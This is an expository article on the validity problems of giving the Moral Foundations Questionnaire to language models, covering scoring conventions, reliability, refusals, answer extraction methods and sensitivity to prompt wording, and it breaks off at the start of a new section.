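# Validity problems in giving the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to language models

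## The questionnaire and what a valid score requires

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is a self-report test from social psychology. Respondents rate about thirty short statements, and their ratings add up to five scores for how much weight they give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity when they judge right and wrong. Since 2022, researchers have also given the test to language models, the systems that underlie chatbots, and reported the scores as the models' moral profiles. Psychologists designed the questionnaire for people and checked it on them, so it is an open question whether the same arithmetic produces a meaningful score for a language model. The answer depends on details of the test that a chart of the five scores doesn't show.

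### Moral foundations theory

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004 to explain why similar moral themes recur in cultures that disagree sharply over particular cases. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory in four claims: some moral concerns are innate, culture then shapes them, people usually reach moral judgments by quick intuition, and there are several distinct concerns, which can conflict. The theory links each foundation to an old survival problem: care to protecting children, fairness to two-way partnerships, loyalty to holding a coalition together, authority to getting along in a hierarchy, and purity (or sanctity) to avoiding disease. Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations because they centre on protecting individuals,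 while loyalty, authority and purity are called the binding foundations because they centre on holding groups together. The theory is descriptive, so a high purity score is neither a merit nor a fault. In the United States, however, liberals tend to score a little higher than conservatives on the individualizing foundations and conservatives tend to score higher on the binding ones, so researchers readily read a foundation profile as a political leaning.

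### The thirty-item questionnaire

Existing measures of moral competence concentrated on empathy and justice. Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011), in *Mapping the Moral Domain*, presented the MFQ as a way to cover the rest of the moral domain as well. The standard form, the MFQ-30, is available as a self-scoring sheet, the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), with 32 items, 30 of which are scored. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant 15 considerations, such as "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally", are to their judgments of right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second part, they rate their agreement with 15 statements, such as "It can never be right to kill a human being", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Both scales have six options, so neither has a neutral midpoint. Each foundation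 has three items in each part.

The two remaining items are unscored catch items, which have obvious answers and are used to detect respondents who are not paying attention to the content. One concerns whether someone was good at maths, which should have no bearing on right and wrong. The other is the statement that doing good is better than doing bad, which almost anyone should accept.

A foundation's score is the sum of its six ratings. Suppose a respondent rates emotional suffering 4, care for the weak 4 and cruelty 5 in the first part. In the second part, she gives a 3 to the statement that compassion is the most crucial virtue, a 5 to the statement that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do, and a 1 to the statement that killing is never right. Her care score is 4 + 4 + 5 + 3 + 5 + 1 = 22 out of 30, slightly above the average of 20.2 listed on the scoring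 sheet for politically moderate Americans. No item is reverse-scored, so a higher rating always raises the score.

Not all studies report the sum on this scale. *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action*, a protocol for a study of online donations, divides it by six to get a mean between 0 and 5, so the 22 becomes 3.67. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) numbers the answers from 1 to 6 and reports sums between 6 and 36, so the 22 becomes 28. That study compared six language models with 1,282 Norwegian respondents. The table shows the Norwegian respondents' averages, before and after subtracting the six extra points, beside the American averages.

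| Foundation | Scored items | Moderate Americans (0–30) | Norwegian sample as published (6–36) | Norwegian sample converted (0–30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1, 7, 12, 17, 23, 28 | 20.2 | 26.7 | 20.7 |
| Fairness | 2, 8, 13, 18, 24, 29 | 20.5 | 27.0 | 21.0 |
| Loyalty | 3, 9, 14, 19, 25, 30 | 16.0 | 21.6 | 15.6 |
| Authority | 4, 10, 15, 20, 26, 31 | 16.5 | 22.0 | 16.0 |
| Purity | 5, 11, 16, 21, 27, 32 | 12.6 | 20.0 | 14.0 |

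Norwegians appear to outscore moderate Americans on care by six and a half points without the conversion, but the gap is half a point once it is applied. Anyone who compares a model's published score with a human average from another study has to check first whether the scores need converting.

### The second version

Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, replaced the questionnaire with the MFQ-2. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and describes the societies most research participants come from.) They cut 116 candidate items to 36 over several rounds of testing in a total of 25 populations. The MFQ-2 has six items for each of six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit or contribution) replace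 fairness. The correlation between the two averaged only .21 across 19 nations, so a person's score on one only weakly predicts their score on the other. A fairness score from the MFQ-30 therefore has no direct counterpart in the MFQ-2.

Papers on language models sometimes list the foundations incorrectly. Some include liberty/oppression, a further foundation that Haidt discussed in 2012, but neither questionnaire has a score for it.

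The answer format changed too. Atari and colleagues dropped the relevance ratings, which had lowered internal consistency and confused some researchers, and replaced the agree–disagree scale on the advice of survey specialists. Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"), and each foundation's score is the average of its six ratings. This scale does have a middle option. Because the theory treats moral judgment as intuitive, Atari and colleagues wrote many items about emotional reactions, such as feeling pain at the sight of neglect or feeling upset at disloyalty to one's country. These are ordinary questions for a person, but it is much less clear what a truthful answer from a language model would be. A model may give a 5 because the sentiment is admirable, or a 1 because it has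 no feelings to report.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability, which is how consistent its results are, and its validity, which is how well its scores reflect the trait the researcher wants to measure. Both come in several kinds, and both are central to *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models.

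Test–retest reliability is closest to the everyday meaning of "reliable". If one person scores 22 on care in March and 21 in April, and another scores 12 and then 13, the care score is reliable in this sense.

Internal consistency concerns a single sitting. People who find cruelty highly relevant to right and wrong should also tend to condemn hurting a defenceless animal, since both items belong to care. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

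α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score),

where each variance measures how much respondents differ. When the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. When every respondent's ratings agree perfectly across the items, alpha is 1. Researchers conventionally ask for at least .70, and the MFQ-30 often falls short of that even in people. The donation protocol cites values from .65 for fairness to .84 for purity, and Andersen and Dichas give .62 to .72 for the Norwegian sample. An alpha of .65 on six items implies an average correlation of only about .24 between any two of them. The shortfall has a partial excuse, which *Risk perception and behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic* repeats: the questionnaire's designers wanted items that spanned the breadth of each foundation and accepted lower consistency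 as the price.

Convergent validity is agreement between a test and other measures of the same or a closely related trait. In the early studies of the MFQ, care scores rose with scores on tests of empathy, and purity scores rose with sensitivity to disgust. If they hadn't, researchers would have had reason to doubt that the items measured care or purity.

Ecological validity is agreement between test scores and behaviour in realistic tasks. For example, people's foundation scores might predict how much money they give to charity. Convergent validity does not guarantee ecological validity, because scores on two questionnaires can correlate even when neither predicts behaviour.

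The factor structure of a test is the pattern of underlying dimensions that accounts for how its answers correlate. Andersen and Dichas's Norwegian data give a rough example. Care and fairness scores correlate at .61, and the three binding foundations correlate with one another at .64 to .67. Correlations between the two groups range from .08 to .37, so the scores form two clear clusters. Five separate dimensions are harder to establish, and *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) reports that five-factor models fit human answers poorly.

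Measurement invariance means that items relate to the trait in the same way in two groups. Without it, a difference in scores may come from how the groups read the items. Psychologists check first for the same factor structure in both groups, then for equally strong links between each item and its factor, and then for equal baselines, so that people with the same level of the trait give the same rating on average. Group averages can be compared only if the last condition is met. When Atari, Graham and Dehghani compared Iranian and American answers to the original questionnaire in 2020, all three conditions failed, and they had trouble translating the item that calls some acts wrong because they are unnatural. The MFQ-2 does better. In 19 nations, five of its foundations met the usual tolerance, but for purity almost 40 per cent of the item baselines differed, above the accepted limit of 25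 per cent. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a study of Dutch translations, lists a lack of invariance among the standing criticisms of the original test, along with low internal consistency and the poor fit of the five-factor model.

If Iranians and Americans cannot be placed on one scale without further work, a comparison between people and language models needs at least as much justification. Ye and colleagues describe a more basic form of the problem, called construct equivalence, which is whether a term such as "values" means the same thing for a model as for a person. They use such terms only for systematic patterns in a model's output and make no claim about an inner psychological state. This restriction is sensible, but a pattern in a model's questionnaire answers might still not appear in its other output.

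Scores must be reliable to be a valid measure of a stable trait, but reliable scores can still be invalid. A respondent who circles 3 for every item of the MFQ-30, today and next month, gets the same scores both times and could do this without reading the items. Each foundation score is 18, which is within two and a half points of the moderate American average on every foundation except purity. Alpha can also be high when scores are invalid. If one respondent answers 1 throughout, another 3 and another 5, the six care items are perfectly correlated across the three respondents, and alpha reaches its maximum of 1 even though none of them considered care.

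Language models can also produce consistent scores that aren't valid for other reasons. If a researcher sets a model to always choose its most probable answer, the same prompt should return the same score each time, so a perfect retest reflects the setting. The questionnaire may also have been in the model's training data, since the items and scoring key are public, and the model may reproduce a memorized pattern of answers. Ye and colleagues call this data contamination.

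### How a language model takes the test

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), the probability of each possible next token xₜ given all the tokens before it. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The program can draw the token at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is, or always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. To administer the MFQ, a researcher puts an instruction, an item and the answer scale into the prompt and looks at what the model produces where the answer should be.

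In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the MFQ-2 to 20 models in a typical way to find out whether models made in China and in the United States answer like the people of those countries. They used the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message, to tell each model to reply only with a number from 1 to 5. In the user's message, they asked how well a statement described the model or its opinions, listed the five options and gave the statement. They gave each model the questionnaire 20 times in each condition and averaged the ratings for each item.

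Andersen and Dichas read the number off without letting the model write anything. They took the probabilities at the position of the first answer token, kept those for the digits 1 to 6, rescaled them to add up to 1 and computed the weighted average. This is first-token scoring. Suppose the rescaled probabilities are .05 for a 2, .10 for a 3, .25 for a 4, .40 for a 5 and .20 for a 6. The weighted average is

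2 × .05 + 3 × .10 + 4 × .25 + 5 × .40 + 6 × .20 = 4.6.

Greedy decoding would give 5, and a single random draw would give 6 one time in five. The same model state therefore yields different ratings under different rules. If all six care items had these probabilities, the care score would be 27.6 using the probability-weighted mean and 30 using greedy decoding, a difference of more than half a standard deviation in the Norwegian sample.

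In human testing, alpha and factor structure describe how answers vary across many respondents, but a model asked once gives only one set of answers. A researcher who wants either statistic has to decide whether the population consists of models, runs, or personas.

### The first studies

Giving the questionnaire to language models goes back to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022), which tested Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations. Delphi had learned from individual cases rather than stated principles, and the researchers wanted to find out which principles it had picked up and whose they were. They expected its answers to reflect the views of young, English-speaking North Americans, who had probably annotated the training data. Delphi could answer only −1, 0 or 1 (bad, neutral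 or good), so it could not use the questionnaire's six-point scale, and the researchers turned each relevance item into ten separate inputs. In early trials, Delphi agreed with all the agreement statements and with rephrasings of them. To tell the foundations apart, the researchers had to count how consistently it rejected mildly opposed versions, such as the statement that one is rarely proud of one's country's history. Care and fairness scored highest and loyalty lowest, as the researchers had expected, but their procedure had little in common with the human test except the subject matter of the items.

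In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) moved from a specialised moral classifier to general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They were concerned that such models had absorbed a political or cultural bias from internet text and would carry it into products built on them. They asked each item 50 times, repeating the instructions each time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and scored the majority answer. They compared the resulting profiles with those of American and Korean respondents, and most of the models' profiles were closest to those of conservatives. They also tested whether the profile stayed stable when unrelated dialogue preceded the questions, whether a prompt could deliberately shift it, and whether a shifted profile was accompanied by different behaviour in a simulated request for a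 charitable donation. (The abstract wrongly lists liberty/oppression among the five foundations; the body has the correct list.) The models are long obsolete and their scores are only of historical interest, but Abdulhai and colleagues already saw that a questionnaire score needs outside support, and they tried to provide some with these additional tests.

### From prompt to interpretation

A model's rating of the statement "I am proud of my country's history" is evidence of its loyalty only if the researcher can turn the answer into a number and the rating does not merely reflect how the questionnaire was given. If the model refuses, or writes a paragraph about the mixed record of nations, the researcher needs a rule for handling the missing score. Because a language model has no country, its rating may depend on whether the prompt addresses the model itself, a typical human or nobody in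 particular. The rating may also change when the answer options are listed in reverse, and earlier items in the conversation can shift it towards the answers already given.

A rating that stays the same through all these changes may still not depend on the statement's content, because a tendency to agree with everything would raise it along with all the other scores. A single sampled digit may also be due to chance, so the researcher has to repeat the question and decide how to combine the answers. Adding the rating to five others assumes that the six loyalty items measure one thing in models, a claim about factor structure that human data cannot establish. If they do, a model with a high loyalty score should also judge betrayal more severely in a concrete case and act accordingly when a task puts loyalty at stake. A researcher who reports a model's loyalty from the questionnaire alone assumes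 this without testing it.

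## Refusals, forced answers and how a reply becomes a number

When a language model refuses an MFQ item or replies without a usable rating, researchers have to decide how to handle the missing answer. When the model does give a rating, they have to decide how to read it. Either decision can change a foundation score by several points.

### Why a model declines to rate itself

A model may decline to answer an item by saying that it is an AI system without personal views, or because the item touches a sensitive subject. Haslett and colleagues gave 20 models the MFQ-2 and 19 items from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, on whether actions such as abortion, divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. Five models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o, refused some of the survey items in all 20 runs.

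An item's wording can also give a model a reason to refuse. In the first part of the MFQ-30, for example, a model rates how relevant someone's emotional suffering is to deciding what is right or wrong. The instruction mentions "your thinking", but a model can answer as if the question were about ethics in general. Many of the self-descriptions in the MFQ-2 concern emotions, so a model that has learnt to deny having feelings has a more obvious reason to refuse them.

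This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Haslett and colleagues kept all 20 models in their MFQ-2 analysis, although their instruction to reply only with a number may have suppressed refusals. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models a wide range of human questionnaires, including the MFQ-30 but not the MFQ-2. Under a neutral prompt, 34 models gave a usable answer to every MFQ-30 item. Only 13 completed a 26-item questionnaire about inner speech, and 15 completed one about mental imagery and other forms of thought. Yet 41 completed a 28-item empathy questionnaire, which also asks about inner life. Items about feelings therefore do not always get fewer usable answers than items about moral relevance. A direct test would give both versions of the MFQ to the same models with the same prompt.

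Plisiecki and colleagues hypothesize that developers may train models to be agreeable and to avoid presenting themselves as human. But they note that models from the same developer differ considerably, which counts against a deliberate policy.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

A model can fail to give a usable answer without refusing the question. For *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues tried to test four models but had to exclude two. They planned 200 conversations per model, each containing the MFQ-30 and a set of short moral scenarios, and instructed the models to return only numbers. Llama 2 tended to repeat each item along with its answer, so its replies exceeded the model's length limit. Gemini Pro usually returned the wrong number of answers, and only three of its outputs were usable. The researchers describe both cases as formatting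 failures and don't mention either model objecting to the questions.

In this study, one missing answer or one number off the scale voided the whole response. The losses also depended on what came earlier in the conversation. Claude 2.1 gave 99 valid responses out of 100 when the MFQ came first, but only 59 when the scenarios came first. These models are obsolete, but a researcher who gives a whole questionnaire in one prompt still risks losing every answer to a single formatting error.

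Plisiecki and colleagues avoided this risk by sending one item per request. They asked for a single integer, took the leading digit if the model added text, and coded any unusable reply as missing, so their counts don't separate refusals from unreadable replies. The leading-digit rule can also mistake a refusal for an answer, because a reply that listed its objections by number would count as a 1. They counted 34 of the 50 models as complete, but one missing item out of 32 was enough to make a model incomplete, so the other 16 did not necessarily refuse the whole test.

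Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, checked by hand 100 replies from each of 17 models against the ratings their program had extracted. The program was right at least 98 per cent of the time for every model. This shows that the recorded ratings match the text, but not how often the models refused, because the program was also counted as correct when it returned a missing value for a refusal.

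### Who the answer is about

A prompt may leave open who is answering, or it may tell the model to answer as itself or as a typical human. This respondent framing affects how many answers are missing and what the answers are about. Plisiecki and colleagues gave every item under three framings and collected 72,150 records per framing. The table shows the missing answers across all the questionnaires they administered.

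| Framing | What the prompt tells the model | Missing answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | It is completing a psychometric questionnaire | 5,113 | 7.1% |
| Typical human | It should answer as an average human being would, and not as an AI | 2,264 | 3.1% |
| Functional analog | It should answer as itself, based on whatever in its own experience as a language model corresponds to the subject of the item | 2,414 | 3.3% |

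Missing answers fell by more than half when the prompt specified a respondent. The neutral prompt's figure of 7 per cent is misleading as a refusal rate because more than half of the missing answers came from one questionnaire, the COPE Inventory, which has 60 items on coping with stress. Under that prompt, 48 of the 50 models gave no usable answer to it, leaving 48 × 60 = 2,880 answers missing. Since the typical-human framing produced only 2,264 missing answers across all questionnaires, at least part of the improvement must have come from the COPE Inventory. When Plisiecki and colleagues calculated their neutral-condition scores, they left out the models that had not answered a questionnaire at all, and 3.2 per cent of the remaining entries were missing.

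Under the typical-human framing, a model's rating is a prediction about people. If a model gives a 4 to pride in one's country's history, the researcher can check the 4 against survey data. A model could predict people's loyalty ratings perfectly and still give loyalty no weight when it advises a user. These ratings measure knowledge of human opinion, so reporting them as the model's own moral profile mislabels them.

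The functional-analog prompt asks for a self-description but also pushes the model towards answering. It tells the model to give its best estimate and adds that a hedged answer is far more useful than a refusal. Plisiecki and colleagues wrote the prompt as a fallback in case the neutral one led to too many refusals, then used it as a robustness check. Many MFQ items have no clear analog. On the item about pride in one's country, a model might rate its pride in its developer, in its users or in nothing at all, so two models that both answer 4 may have rated different things.

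The neutral framing leaves this choice to the model. If one model answers as an AI assistant and another as an average person, the difference between their scores may have little to do with morality. Plisiecki and colleagues found some support for this when they compared how much models disagreed on each item under the neutral and typical-human framings. Items about imagery, inner speech and empathy were among those on which disagreement shrank most under the typical-human framing. Models' neutral-framing answers to the items on which disagreement shrank also correlated at .86 with the main dimension on which the models differed across all the questionnaires. Much of the variation between models thus seems to depend on how readily they describe themselves as having human experiences.

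Other studies framed the respondent differently. Nunes and colleagues told their models that they were an artificial intelligence that responds to psychological scales. Haslett and colleagues either left the respondent open or told the model that it came from China or the United States. On the World Values Survey, they had to exclude five models when the respondent was left open and three when it was given a nationality. Andersen and Dichas report that at least one of their models responded to the content of the items only after they gave it the persona of a Norwegian respondent. In the last two studies, personas produced more usable answers, but those answers came from an assigned character and cannot fill the gaps in the model's own profile.

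### Instructions that force a rating

*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, distinguishes three ways to obtain a closed answer: reading the probabilities of the answer tokens, restricting what the model may write, and letting it write freely before classifying the text in a second step. Researchers can restrict the output through instructions alone. Jung and colleagues added strongly worded format instructions to their prompts, which included the MFQ-30, to reduce refusals. A researcher can also make the program block every token that does not belong to a valid answer, so that the model cannot refuse even if it otherwise would have.

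With current models, instructions can almost eliminate missing answers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked for each answer in JSON, a structured text format. Of the 258,097 replies, 99.96 per cent contained a readable rating, and every model refused less than once in a thousand times. The wording of his new items cannot be the main reason, although most of them describe observable chatbot behaviour and avoid phrases such as "I feel". About 33,000 of the replies were to the Big Five Inventory, a human personality questionnaire, and even if all of the roughly 100 unreadable replies had come from it, its failure rate would be only 0.3 per cent. The format instruction and the choice of models are more likely explanations, but the study did not vary either of them.

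High response rates do not carry over to every kind of question. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about their preferences on matters such as shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, using several prompt formats on the same topics. The models gave usable answers 71.9 per cent of the time when asked for an exchange rate between two outcomes, and 92.3 per cent of the time when the prompt described the intensity of an outcome in words. These formats are not self-report scales like the MFQ, but the results show that refusal rates depend on both the model and the question format.

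A forced rating may not match what the model would write if it were free to choose. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies which found that closed answers can differ strongly from open ones. A model that would normally describe arguments on both sides of an item about chastity has to pick a number, and that number may depend on small details of the prompt because nothing else determines it. The score also hides the fact that the model would have declined to answer, which may be the most informative thing about its response to that item. Researchers can preserve this information by first asking without the strict instruction and reporting how many items the model declined.

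Researchers can also repeat a question until the model gives a rating. This works if refusals are occasional, but the score then describes only the times the model answered. If a model refuses nine times out of ten and answers 5 on the tenth, a score of 5 represents a tenth of its behaviour. Repetition doesn't help with the models that refused World Values Survey items in all 20 runs.

### Dropping models and filling gaps

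A study that compares models can safely leave out the ones that refuse only if refusal is unrelated to the scores. This is unlikely for the MFQ. A model that declines to say whether it is proud of its country might well have given a low rating if the prompt had made it answer.

Dropping models that refuse to answer can reverse a comparison. Suppose two companies have five models each. Company A's models all answer the loyalty items and average 16. Company B's models would score 10, 11, 15, 19 and 20 if they all answered, an average of 15. If the two lowest-scoring models refuse and the researcher drops them, the other three average 18. Company B then appears two points more loyal than company A, though it would have scored one point lower if all its models had answered.

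In practice, exclusions are rarely spread evenly across models. Haslett and colleagues compared American and Chinese models on the World Values Survey, but had to leave three American and two Chinese models out of their main comparison. They partly addressed this by repeating their analysis of individual items with the nationality prompts, which let them include several of the excluded models, and they found the same pattern. Hung excluded three of his eight models, including Claude, because they gave too few usable answers for a balanced analysis. All eight had passed a preliminary check for refusals, but the check only required them to respond to half of the test questions. His main results therefore apply only to the five models that gave enough usable answers.

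A researcher can keep a model that skipped some items in the study by filling in the missing answers. Plisiecki and colleagues replaced each one with the average rating from the models that had answered that item. This pulls the scores of models that refuse towards the average. For example, suppose a model answers three of the six loyalty items with a 1 and refuses the other three, which other models rate 3 on average. Its loyalty score becomes 3 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 12, and nine of those points come from other models. If the researcher instead uses the model's own average, the score is 6. That assumes the model would have rated the refused items like the ones it answered, which is doubtful if it refused them because they were more sensitive.

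Filling in missing answers does little harm when a model has missed one item in thirty, but it can also replace almost all the data. For the COPE Inventory, Plisiecki and colleagues had scores for only two models and used the average for the other 48. This had little effect on their overall result because the COPE was one of 45 questionnaires, but it would have made a comparison of models on coping alone meaningless. A study of the MFQ should therefore report the number of missing answers for each model on each foundation, because a total over all items could hide the fact that a purity score is based on only two answers.

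### Reading the text or the first token

Researchers can extract a digit from the model's written reply or use first-token scoring. First-token scoring requires the token probabilities, which many commercial services restrict. Contreras could obtain them for only 7 of his 25 models. Some services return them for just the 20 most probable tokens, so an unlikely answer option may be missing.

First-token scoring is attractive because it never produces a missing answer, but this is also its main weakness, because it can hide a refusal. A model might give a probability of .98 to words that would begin a refusal, such as the "As" of "As an AI", and divide the remaining .02 among the ratings 0 to 5 as .001, .001, .002, .004, .007 and .005. After rescaling, these become .05, .05, .10, .20, .35 and .25. A model that always answered with a digit could have the same rescaled probabilities. The researcher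 can tell the two models apart only by recording the total probability of the digits before rescaling.

Andersen and Dichas began by reading the models' written answers, but a Norwegian model from the NorMistral family wrote prose instead of digits, and the small Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly repeated a single digit. They switched to first-token scoring and obtained ratings from all six models. At first, one NorMistral model almost always gave a 1, which they attribute to that digit having the lowest index in the model's vocabulary. They corrected this by ending the prompt with the Norwegian word for "Answer:", and the order of the foundations stayed the same across four variants of the ending. Even so, both NorMistral models and Qwen2.5-1.5B failed the catch items, so their ratings still did not depend on the content of the questions.

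The probabilities at the first token also may not match the model's eventual choice, because a model may begin with "My answer is" and give the digit afterwards. The problem is worse with models that write out their reasoning before answering, for which the researcher has to use the first token after the reasoning. Jung and colleagues read the written text for the MFQ because earlier work on multiple-choice questions had found text answers more reliable.

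Ahnert and colleagues provide the largest comparison, with 32 million simulated answers from 10 models. The models predicted how people with given characteristics would answer political surveys, rather than answering for themselves. The researchers listed the answer options in four ways, in full or with letters and in the original or reversed order, and measured how well a model's answers agreed across the four. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, the largest models reached only .27 with plain first-token probabilities. Agreement rose to .53 when the program allowed only valid answer tokens, to .74 when the model had to write one valid option in JSON, and to .76 when it wrote freely and then classified its own text.

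The written format also predicted people's votes better than first-token probabilities did. But on the one survey with a five-point rating scale, first-token probabilities and the JSON format did not differ significantly in accuracy. The case against first-token scoring is therefore stronger on consistency than on accuracy, at least for the kind of scale the MFQ uses.

Contreras found almost no difference between the two approaches for the seven models with available probabilities, where the average of 30 written answers correlated at .999 with the probability-weighted score. This is expected when a model reliably puts a digit in the required place, because each written answer is then a random draw from the digit probabilities, and the average of many draws approaches their weighted mean. The choice of method matters most for models that tend to refuse, write prose or start with an introductory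 phrase, and their first-token scores need to be checked against their written replies.

### Majority vote and averaging

The researcher then has to turn the probabilities or repeated answers into one rating. The rescaled probabilities in the example above show how much the result can depend on this step.

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | .05 | .05 | .10 | .20 | .35 | .25 |

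The most likely answer is 4, but the mean is

0 × .05 + 1 × .05 + 2 × .10 + 3 × .20 + 4 × .35 + 5 × .25 = 3.5.

Six such items would give a foundation score of 24 from the most likely answers and 21 from the means.

A majority vote over repeated answers estimates the most likely rating, but it can be unstable. If the researcher asks this item 50 times, the model should answer 4 about 17 or 18 times and 5 about 12 or 13 times. In roughly one in six such series, the 5s will outnumber the 4s by chance, which raises the item's rating by a whole point. The average of the 50 answers would usually lie between 3.1 and 3.9. A majority vote also discards the spread of the answers, so a model that always answers 4 and a model with the probabilities in the table receive the same rating.

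Averaging retains more information, but it treats the steps of the scale as equal and can produce a rating that the model rarely gives. A model that answers 0 half the time and 5 the other half has a mean of 2.5, which looks like moderate agreement. The majority vote would be arbitrary here too, and only the full distribution shows that the answers are split between the two extremes.

Whether to report the most probable rating or the mean depends on the purpose. Ahnert and colleagues used the most probable option to predict one individual's answer and averaged the distributions to describe a group. For an MFQ profile of a model that users will consult many times, the mean is usually the better summary because it reflects all the answers they would get. If the application always takes the model's most probable answer, that rating is closer to what users will see.

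## Prompt wording and the format of the answer scale

The MFQ fixes the wording of its items and answer options, but a researcher who turns it into a prompt must still decide whether the options run from low to high or high to low, whether the digits start at 0 or 1, and whether the prompt ends in a colon, a question mark or a phrase such as "My answer is". These choices are unrelated to morality, but they can change a language model's score on a foundation by several points, which is as much as many of the differences that researchers interpret.

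### Seventeen models and three changes

Jung and colleagues measured these effects on the MFQ itself. They gave it to 17 models, from the small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and sent each item in a separate request so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They kept each model's default temperature and ran the questionnaire five times with different random seeds. They then made one change at a time: rewording the items, reversing the order of the answer options, or ending the prompt with "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:". They measured answer consistency, the share of answers that stayed the same after the change. The table lists the MFQ results, averaged over the five runs.

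| Model | Reworded items | Reversed options | Changed punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | .85 | .59 | .97 |
| Gemma 3 1B | .62 | .47 | .61 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .65 | .69 | .85 |
| Gemma 3 12B | .41 | .55 | .92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .65 | .63 | .92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .64 | .40 | .88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .63 | .72 | .92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .74 | .71 | .96 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | .59 | .65 | .97 |
| Mistral-Large 123B | .55 | .69 | .95 |
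| Qwen 3 4B | .79 | .57 | .93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .65 | .45 | .91 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | .49 | .48 | .91 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | .67 | .59 | .96 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .56 | .47 | .97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .56 | .59 | .71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .62 | .62 | .67 |
| Average of the 17 models | .63 | .58 | .88 |

On average, the models changed about 11 of their 30 answers when the items were reworded, 13 when the options were reversed, and three or four when a question mark replaced the colon. Jung and colleagues conclude that models handle new wording and punctuation acceptably but do poorly with reversed options. For the MFQ, the raw figures for rewording and reversal are much closer than this conclusion suggests, and six of the 17 models kept more of their answers after the reversal than after the rewording. Jung and colleagues judged the two changes differently mainly because they compared the rewording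 results with human performance and the reversal results with a perfect score of 1.

### Reworded items and the human baseline

A human baseline makes sense for rewording because no two sentences mean exactly the same, so a respondent who reads carefully should change some answers. GPT-5 drafted the new versions, and two researchers edited them. Some are very close to the original. For example, the statement that it can never be right to kill a human being became "Taking a human life is always morally wrong." Others changed the strength of the claim. "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" became "For a good society, justice is essential", which a respondent can accept while rejecting the original. In an item about rich children inheriting a lot of money, "morally wrong" became "unconscionable".

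Jung and colleagues asked 150 people in the United States, recruited with quotas for age and education, to answer both versions. Six failed an attention check, which left 144. Jung and colleagues counted a model as acceptable if its consistency was not an outlier among the human values. No model fell below the lower limit on the MFQ.

This criterion is lenient. The lower limit was the first quartile of the human values minus one and a half times the distance between the first and third quartiles. If the middle half of people kept between 50 and 70 per cent of their answers, for example, the limit would be .50 − 1.5 × .20 = .20, and a model that changed four answers out of five would still pass. However, people answered both versions in one session and may have remembered their earlier ratings, which would have raised the human values and made the standard stricter. The result supports the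 modest claim that models are not abnormally sensitive to rewording, but it doesn't show that a model's score would stay similar on a new set of items.

### How much of the change is chance

Answer consistency also falls below 1 when a researcher changes nothing at all, because a model that samples its answers can give different ones to the same prompt. With the answer probabilities from the earlier example of majority voting, two independent answers to the identical prompt agree with probability

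.05² + .05² + .10² + .20² + .35² + .25² = .24.

The punctuation test gives a rough idea of how much chance contributed, since a question mark should hardly affect the meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only 67 per cent of its answers when the punctuation changed and 62 per cent when the options were reversed, so the reversal changed only slightly more answers than the punctuation did. Qwen 2.5 72B kept 97 per cent of its answers with the new punctuation but only 47 per cent with the reversed options. Chance cannot explain this drop, because it would have affected both tests.

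A perfect score of 1 is too strict a standard for reversal. Jung and colleagues chose it because earlier research had found that reversing the options has little or no effect on people, but they collected no human data on reversal themselves. Reversal can leave people's average scores unchanged even if many individuals change their answers. The average of .88 for punctuation changes is a fairer standard, and the reversal score of .58 is still far below it.

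Consistency also doesn't measure the size or direction of the changes. A move from 4 to 5 counts the same as a move from 0 to 5. With a consistency of .58, two or three of the six answers in each foundation change. If they all rise by one point, the foundation score rises by two or three. If some rise and others fall, the score may stay the same.

### The words before the answer

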